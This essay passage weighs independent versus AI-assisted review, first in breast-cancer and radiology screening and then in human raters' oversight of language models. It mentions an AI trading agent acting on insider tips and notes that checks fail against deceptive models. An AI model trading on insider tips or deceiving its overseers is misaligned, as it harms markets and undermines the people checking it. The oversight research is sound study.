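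However, the English centres chose their own method, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict. Better readers or different patients might therefore explain part of the result. Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference at six centres that used both methods, which makes that explanation less likely.

Cooper and colleagues also describe a follow-up in which the Dutch researchers asked a third reader to settle the earlier disagreements. With this simulated arbitration, hiding the first reader's verdict from the second led to slightly fewer recalls (2.2% against 2.3%) and more detected cancers (6.8 against 6.3 per 1,000). Hiding the verdict produces more disagreements, and a programme benefits most if someone reviews them.

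### AI as a separate reader or an adviser

Screening programmes can also give the second reading to an AI. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that programmes use AI to read scans independently, to decide how many people read each scan, or to mark the image. Only the first use provides a verdict that people can compare with one they reached without the AI.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of this kind called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm, and the radiologists saw neither the AI's result nor each other's. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

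The trial found 269 cancers. The two radiologists had flagged 250 of them, the AI had flagged 246, and one radiologist plus the AI had flagged 261. The AI could therefore replace one radiologist without reducing the number of cancers detected. In the prospective study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists also didn't see the AI's results until they met to discuss the flagged scans.

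In ScreenTrustCAD, the readings were separate only until the discussion, when radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on the image. They seem to have trusted the AI's flags less than their colleagues' flags. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by radiologists but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI. These figures appear to cover scans that only one reader had flagged, because the recall rate was 57.2% when two radiologists had flagged the scan. The radiologists may have been right to dismiss more of the AI's flags, but the trial's cancer count would not include any cancers they dismissed.

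Another Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram and to help them find suspicious areas, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

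*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for almost 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but the trial's margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore establishes that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but it does not establish that AI support prevented interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

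MASAI is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, because the trial assigned women to it at random. It cannot show how much a radiologist's agreement with the AI adds as evidence, because the radiologists had the AI's help while they read and the trial has no record of what they would have decided alone. The AI also changed how many people read each scan, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of giving more attention to risky cases.

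ScreenTrustCAD recorded the verdicts needed for that comparison, but only for women whom at least one reader flagged. Women whose scans all three readers passed had no biopsy, so the trial data cannot show how many cancers all three missed.

### Cancers that AI and radiologists both miss

The ScreenTrustCAD figures can still be used to estimate how many cancers the AI and radiologists would both have missed if their misses were independent. Of the 269 cancers, only the AI flagged 19 and only radiologists flagged 23, which leaves 227 that both flagged. The AI therefore missed 23 of the 250 cancers that radiologists flagged. If it had missed the same proportion of the cancers that radiologists overlooked, it would have missed about two in addition to the 19 it caught.

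The real number was almost certainly much higher. At the rate in MASAI's comparison group, about 98 of 55,581 women would have interval cancers after two radiologists had read their scans. Even if those 98 included all of the AI's 19 extra cancers, about 79 would remain. Some would have been invisible at screening, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them were.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a retrospective study that applied an AI to the scans of 2,041 women with cancer. Screening had detected 1,479 of the cancers, and the other 562 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. When the AI was set to catch as many cancers as the first human reader, it flagged 79% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 25% of the interval cancers.

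If the AI's misses had been unrelated to the screening programme's, the two would have missed about 204 of the same cancers. They actually missed 423 in common, which gives an error correlation (φ) of about 0.5 among women with cancer. Some of the interval cancers were probably not visible to anyone, which raises the correlation through no fault of either reader. The AI flagged 139 cancers that the programme had missed, so it could add evidence, but much less than its overall detection rate of 64% would imply.

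Seeing the AI's answer can make radiologists' mistakes even more like its own.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for describing breast findings. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

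Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. The experienced group therefore approved 82% of right suggestions and at most 54.5% of wrong ones, which gives their approval a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5. If the inexperienced group's mistakes all matched the suggestions, their approval was no evidence that a suggestion was right.

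The gap between right and wrong suggestions includes the harm from wrong suggestions and, probably, some help from right ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, that also had radiologists read without AI. Six radiologists each read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The phases were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

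When the altered recommendation appeared before the radiologists decided, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When it appeared after they had given a first answer, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. Giving an answer first therefore did little to protect the final decision, although a record of that answer would still show what the radiologist thought without help.

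With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the heatmaps came in the last phase. The method may also have made heatmaps look more useful than they are in ordinary work. The researchers changed the AI's recommendation, and if they left the heatmap unchanged, it still showed what the AI had originally responded to, so a radiologist could notice the mismatch. When the AI itself makes a mistake, its heatmap may match the mistaken recommendation.

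The least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice more often than the most experienced, but each group had only two people, so this is weak evidence. Half the scans in the experiment showed cancer, and the AI's advice was wrong far more often than in a clinic, so the rates are a poor guide to how often radiologists are misled in practice.

In July 2026, Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published an experiment in *Radiology* on how a commercial AI's mistakes affect people reading mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. The 60 scans in the analysis included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy scans on which it had raised a false alarm.

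Without AI, readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when they used it. The effect was the opposite on the false alarms, where the typical reader correctly cleared 21% of the healthy scans without AI and 39% with it.

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers with AI looked at fewer points (0.44 per second instead of 0.47) and spent less time on each (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers think readers searched less when the AI had not marked the right place. The changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark.

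Such a reduction in searching could explain why the AI's misses did more damage than its false alarms. When the AI wrongly flags an area, the reader can examine it and may find a harmless explanation, but to find a cancer the AI missed, the reader has to search the whole image as if the AI were not there.

The scores may also have reassured readers. On one healthy scan, the AI marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on this scan without AI, but only two did so with it. More generally, the AI seems to have made readers less willing to recall women in both groups of scans. Readers would then catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women, even if they had become no better at telling the two groups apart.

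Readers and the AI also seem to make some of the same errors. Before seeing any of the AI's marks, the typical reader wrongly recalled 79% of the healthy scans on which the AI had raised a false alarm, probably because those scans look suspicious to both people and software. The experiment had ten readers, one AI product and mistakes on nearly half the scans, so its results don't show how large these effects are in routine screening.

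### Underweighting the AI while counting its evidence twice

The radiologists in these experiments often followed bad advice, which suggests that they trusted AI too much. But in a chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), radiologists gave an AI too little weight, yet still made some judgements worse by using it. Their paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, was first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026.

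The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital system. They showed the radiologists each X-ray either alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, with the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), or with both. The AI had only the X-ray.

Most radiologists saw different patients under each combination. A smaller group assessed the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between repeats. Another group assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these two groups, the researchers could see how a radiologist's opinion of an X-ray changed after they learned the AI's estimate.

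Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average. The gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were not ignoring it. They became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability but less accurate when its estimate was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

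Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which suggests that radiologists can use information the AI lacks. However, the five specialists who set the standard had also read the clinical history, so part of the gain may come from giving the radiologists the same information as the specialists.

To find out why the AI's estimates did not help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds:

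log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log odds from the radiologist's own evidence

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on their own, both equal to 1. They would also calculate the AI's likelihood ratio given what they already knew, since both had looked at the same X-ray. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own evidence. That model also used a likelihood ratio that ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologists' own, which is a form of correlation neglect.

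A radiologist can make both errors at once, even though counting shared evidence twice ought to make the AI too influential, because the errors affect different parts of the judgement. A radiologist who ignores the overlap misinterprets the AI's estimate, including whether it counts for or against disease. The same radiologist can then underweight the estimate by adjusting their own judgement too little in response.

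Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's estimate is 40%. On its own, this is strong evidence for the condition, because it multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by six. But the AI's estimate is based partly on the same shadow. Suppose the AI usually gives a higher estimate when such a shadow is a sign of disease. For someone who has already seen the shadow, an estimate of only 40% is then slight evidence against the condition, with a likelihood ratio of, say, 0.8.

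The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate from 20% to about 17%. A radiologist who ignored the overlap and gave the AI full weight would raise it to 60%. One who ignored the overlap but gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 would raise it to about 28%, which is a much smaller change than the AI's estimate seems to justify but is still in the wrong direction.

When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although the best use of both sources would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight could not alone cause this, because a radiologist who interpreted it correctly would still move part of the way towards the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability led radiologists to revise only upwards, but radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

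In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap would lead radiologists to misread the direction of the AI's evidence, and seeing the AI's estimate increased their errors. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would not lead them to overstate the evidence, and seeing the estimate reduced their errors by more than twice as much as it raised them in the first group. In the rest, ignoring the overlap would lead them to overstate the evidence but still read its direction correctly, and their errors rose slightly. Across all the assessments, the gains and losses almost exactly balanced.

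The radiologists' unaided readings contained evidence that the AI lacked. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities of disease, radiologists gave higher probabilities to those from patients who had the disease. But the two sets of readings were not conditionally independent, because among X-rays from patients without the disease, radiologists tended to give higher probabilities when the AI did. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's unaided reading and the AI's estimate was more accurate than the AI alone, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

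Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately. Under their calculated policy, the AI would decide some cases alone, and radiologists would decide most of the others without seeing its estimate. This would reduce both errors and costs, but most patients would get only one opinion. A hospital that wanted two could use a formula to combine the radiologist's unaided opinion with the AI's estimate, although the researchers note that radiologists might change what they report if they knew this.

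The AI in the study dates from 2019 and gave only a probability for each condition, so newer systems that explain their findings may affect radiologists differently. The radiologists also varied a lot, and 48% of them improved with the AI. They had little time to learn its strengths, whereas radiologists in a hospital may use the same system for years.

### Learning or deference in a hospital system

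*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines such long-term use at a large American academic health system. Its radiologists check CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, eight sites began using an AI that flags suspected clots with an orange alert and an image of the suspicious area. The study covers 117,063 scans from before and after the AI was introduced.

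In the first year with AI, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases throughout the period.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned from experience that the AI's flags were usually right, or that they began checking the flags less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid liability for missed clots. The table shows how learning and deference could produce the same rejection rate but have opposite effects on the value of an approval. It uses a hypothetical year in which the AI flags 1,000 scans and 850 of them show a clot.

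| Illustrative figures | First year | Second year, if radiologists learned | Second year, if radiologists deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags rejected | 180 | 0 | 72 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 120 | 120 | 48 |
| All flags rejected | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Right flags approved | 79% | 100% | 92% |
| Wrong flags approved | 20% | 20% | 68% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 3.9 | 5 | 1.3 |

In the learning column, radiologists stop rejecting correct flags but still reject as many incorrect ones as before. In the deference column, they reject fewer of both. The hospital's figures fit both columns, because they show how often radiologists rejected a flag but not whether the flag was correct.

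The study's other findings do not settle the matter. Death rates stayed about the same after the AI arrived, as did the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot, at just over 10%, but gains and losses could have offset each other in both measures. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about 26% of the AI's alerts to inspect them agreed with the AI 91% of the time, while those who inspected 8% or 45% agreed only 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that these last two groups may have reached the same rate in different ways, with the 8% group relying on their own judgement and skipping the alerts, and the 45% group examining the AI's evidence and finding reasons to reject it.

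Some patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 65% of cases and both found a clot in 31%. These results give only limited support to the radiologists' rejections, because the percentages are consistent with a group of only about 26 patients. Clots can also form or dissolve within a month, and doctors order second scans mainly for patients who still worry them. The radiologist reading the second scan also had the AI's answer, so agreement between them is not an independent check on the first scan.

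To tell whether radiologists had learned from the AI or come to defer to it, the health system would need correct answers for a sample of flagged scans from each year, including scans where the radiologist accepted the flag. Specialists could supply these answers if they saw neither the AI's result nor the original report. Over time, radiologists who had learned would approve more of the correct flags without approving more of the wrong ones, while those who had come to defer would approve more of both.

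The hospital could also run the AI on scans from before 2019 to see how often radiologists agreed with it when they could not have seen its answer, though differences in patients and staff between the two periods would complicate the comparison. A better test would be to hide the AI's alert on a random sample of new scans until the radiologist had recorded a diagnosis. Radiologists who had come to depend on the alerts would miss more clots on those scans than they did before the AI arrived, while those who had only learned when to trust it should do as well as before.

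## What do human raters add when they check language models?

Developers of language models use people, called raters, to judge the models' outputs. A rater's verdict on one output may shape the model's later answers, whereas a hospital uses a radiologist's verdict to treat one patient. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, raters score or compare outputs and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers also use human judgements to test models before release and to look for harmful behaviour afterwards. When an AI does the rating, developers still need people to check how well it rates.

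Raters struggle as outputs grow longer and more technical. Someone who cannot follow a proof or a long program may approve it because it looks competent. Researchers on scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, look for ways to let people judge AI systems that may know more than they do. Most of their proposals have an AI help the rater, for example by pointing out flaws, arguing for each side or dividing the task into smaller parts. This may help raters catch errors they would otherwise miss, but it also exposes them to a model's view before they judge.

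### Errors that people catch and models miss

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both effects. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets that resemble AI oversight work. For some items, people decided whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. For others, they judged which reply a user had preferred, or whether statements about a culture were true.

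Three people judged each item without help, and the researchers treated the most common judgment as the answer of a committee. The table compares these committees with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would be right on 78.0%. The results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash were similar, with the committee right and Gemini wrong on 13.2% of all items.

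On the held-out test items, human and model errors had a correlation (φ) of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. The committees were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets, so they would have been the more useful second checker. These results fit the earlier evidence that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

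Some of the human advantage came from caution. On household tasks that named specific objects and actions, the committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. But the committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that the committees accepted.

On the cultural questions, familiarity with multiple-choice tests may have helped people. Each question offered several answers to mark true or false, and 93% of questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, the committee alone was right 96 times and Sonnet alone 23 times. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, Sonnet alone was right 133 times and the committee alone 20 times. A program that flagged every question where Sonnet marked more than one answer true could have caught some of the same errors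 without a human reviewer.

Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. They looked for datasets where a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected others because models did too well on them. On one rejected test, which involved finding hidden flaws in programs, the screening model was right 95.8% of the time. A developer therefore cannot use the 12.7% to estimate how often people would correct a model in ordinary use. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used a different set of tasks, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items.

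### Fewer corrections with help

Other raters judged the same 3,957 items with one of two kinds of AI help. Raters given ranked suggestions saw Sonnet's three best answers, with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's ranking and confidence so that raters could not just pick its top-ranked answer. For raters given divided subtasks, Gemini split each item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others blank. Raters could change the filled-in answers. Gemini then combined the answers for the rater to review, or divided the unsolved parts further.

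The table shows how the committees did with and without help. Each kind of help has its own comparison model, so the unassisted figures differ slightly.

| | Sonnet, no help | Sonnet, ranked suggestions | Gemini, no help | Gemini, divided subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Committee right when model right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Committee right when model wrong (correction rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
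| Likelihood ratio of agreement, at least | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.14 |

Divided subtasks raised the committees' overall accuracy by two percentage points, but committees with this help corrected only about 22 of every 100 model errors, compared with 36 without it. The accuracy gain came from items that the model already got right, so a developer who measured only accuracy would miss the drop in corrected errors.

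The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the other figures. Without help, the committee and Sonnet were both right on 49.8% of items. Sonnet was right on 65.3%, so the committee matched 76.3% of its right answers. When Sonnet was wrong, the committee was also wrong 63.3% of the time. If every item had only two possible answers, their wrong answers would always match, and the likelihood ratio of agreement would be 76.3 ÷ 63.3, or about 1.20.

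With ranked suggestions, the committee matched 83.6% of Sonnet's right answers and was wrong on 79.4% of the items Sonnet got wrong, a ratio of about 1.05. Without review, a Sonnet answer has a 65.3% chance of being right. That chance rises to 69.4% when an unassisted committee agrees, but only to 66.5% when a committee with ranked suggestions agrees.

These ratios are lower bounds because many items had more than two possible answers, and a committee that was wrong did not always give the same wrong answer as Sonnet.

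Raters still chose Sonnet's favourite answer when its ranking was hidden. When that answer was wrong but another of Sonnet's suggestions was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one in the deception dataset, and 16% did in the dataset of preferred replies. Sonnet may have written better reasons for the answers it favoured, or raters may have found the same wrong answers plausible.

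In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after tips from an insider, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three people who judged it alone agreed. The three people with suggestions saw a reason for each answer. They all chose "deceptive", but were less confident on average than those who judged alone.

When subtasks were divided, raters often had little to do except check the model's answers. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and it left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions.

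The effects varied greatly between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but ranked suggestions lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of difficult factual questions. The benchmarked models could search the web for the factual and cultural questions, but the assistants could not. Raters therefore had help from a weaker system than the one being benchmarked, which may explain much of the drop on the factual questions.

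The comparison is also not a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. In some conditions, a few people had a lot of influence. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgements about household robots, compared with 43 in the condition with divided subtasks. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

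The raters with help did worse when the model was wrong but better when it was right, as one would expect if they were relying on the model. Differences in ability alone would not easily explain this pattern, because less able raters would normally do worse on all kinds of items.

### Choosing between the person and the model

A rater's correction improves the final decision only if someone can tell when to prefer the rater's answer. In what researchers call hybridisation, people and an AI answer separately, and a rule chooses between their answers. The rule usually relies on confidence, for instance by keeping the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence is low.

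Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pair. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the hybrid was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the human and the model alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone.

Confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the human committees was 64%, with confidence measured by how much the three raters agreed.

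Models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. The researchers measured one kind of confidence by asking each model the same question five times. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases where the human committee was unanimously right. The rule kept the model's answer in a tie, so it discarded the committee's correct answer in all 39 cases.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a narrower task. Human raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini. Their majority votes were right on 80.6% of the sentences, while an AI fact-checker that searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times was right on 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the AI's ratings agreed, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human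 answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

This method leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 111 of those were among the 280 sent to human raters, so more than half of its errors never reached them. Even if the raters had been right about every sentence they saw, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

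### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help could improve the raters' answers on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. They divided raters into ten groups. One worked without AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One of the assisted groups saw arguments from the AI for both possible verdicts.

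Only search results with selected quotations clearly improved raters' accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the rates were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

The researchers reduced each judgement to accurate or inaccurate, so these figures also give a likelihood ratio. Without help, raters agreed with 71.3% of right verdicts and about 38.5% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.9. With the evidence, they agreed with 79.3% and about 36%, a ratio of about 2.2. The AI's help made the raters' agreement slightly stronger evidence that a verdict was right, even though the AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences.

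Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, as did raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score. Raters who saw only a verdict also appeared to be less accurate when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A quotation can help a rater even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater may notice that it concerns a different year or contradicts the sentence being checked. A rater who sees only the AI's verdict is given no evidence to check. Even with quotations, the rater still depends partly on the AI, which chooses the pages and passages to show. If it overlooks an important source, the rater may too.

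Raters who saw arguments for both verdicts did not follow wrong verdicts more often than unassisted raters, but they were no more accurate either. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers suspect that some ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so an AI that argued better might have helped more.

In a further experiment, majority votes of raters who saw the evidence raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. This experiment was open to people who had already practised the task, which may account for part of the gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the system might do slightly worse on new ones.

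When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, the average accuracy of individual raters without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, the evidence no longer clearly improved accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. A developer who tests a form of help on beginners may therefore need to test it again once those raters have experience.

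### Questioning the model

Raters who can question a model might expose its errors by asking for details or catching it in a contradiction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People answered each question, talked to an OpenAI model from 2023, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had already put the questions to the model directly, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

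People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

Their agreement with the model was still some evidence that it was right. The model's original answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions people saw, and people corrected 72 of those (37.5%). Their overall score of 71% implies that they also ended up right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. They therefore agreed with about 82% of its right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Their agreement thus raises the odds that the model is right from 3:1 to about 3.9:1. So people can lower accuracy when they make the final decision, even though their agreement provides evidence that the model is right.

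Some of these corrections came from the model, which argued for the right answer in 20 of the 72 conversations after giving the wrong one. In another 40, people found contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work well against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. However, on the questions the model had originally got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, presenting both sides helps in the cases where a reviewer's independent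 judgement matters most.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Some also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%.

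Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can include many true statements, and someone who confirms those statements may trust the conclusion more even though the mistake is elsewhere. The list of questions may also have directed people away from the mistake, since legal, medical and language experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful.

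Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the people who had seen the answers. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than almost everyone in it. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the wider spread is what one would expect if seeing GPT-4's answers moved people's scores closer to GPT-4's own.

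If the ten people's errors had been unrelated to GPT-4's, their agreement would have had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 (73% divided by 27%). The real ratio was probably lower, because some questions were hard for both.

The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), cautions that these results apply only to simple methods and do not show that scalable oversight in general will fail.

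### Where an earlier success came from

The disappointing results contrast with a well-known earlier experiment at Anthropic. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well they did. The design imitates a future in which nobody knows more than the model, except that experts are available to mark the answers.

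In a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of experts, people answered two sets of multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The other came from QuALITY and tested their understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, which they had only five minutes to read. On both sets, people with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

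Bowman and colleagues suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the assistant. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that on the exam questions people sent more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they ended up right (4.5). In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6.

Recchia and colleagues think people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and accepted the model's answer when they couldn't. This strategy can help both parties when they know different things, even if neither can spot a flaw in the other's reasoning. Bowman and colleagues had tried to limit what people knew by leaving out one unusually high scorer for each set of questions, but the others could still have known things the model did not.

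The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, because hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The reanalysis also found no such pattern for the reading questions, where people and the model may have helped each other in another way. Recchia and colleagues therefore conclude only that people's own knowledge probably contributed to the gains.

### When models know more than their reviewers

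If a reviewer catches errors only by already knowing the answer, the reviewer's approval will become weaker evidence as models improve. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 20% of questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest. If the model's errors are spread evenly across the questions, the reviewer approves every right answer and 80% of wrong ones, so approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If a later model has learned everything the reviewer knows, the reviewer will approve all of its wrong answers too, and the ratio will fall to 1.

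A gap in accuracy does not have this effect by itself. The earlier reviewer is right on 80% of two-answer questions and makes errors unrelated to the model's, so the reviewer's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 whether the model is right 75% of the time or 99%. But with the 99% model, the two disagree and the reviewer is wrong on 19.8% of questions, while they disagree and the model is wrong on only 0.8%. Anyone who investigated all the disagreements would find about 25 mistakes by the reviewer for each one by the model.

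Experiments have found that people add less when the AI is better than they are. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were less accurate.

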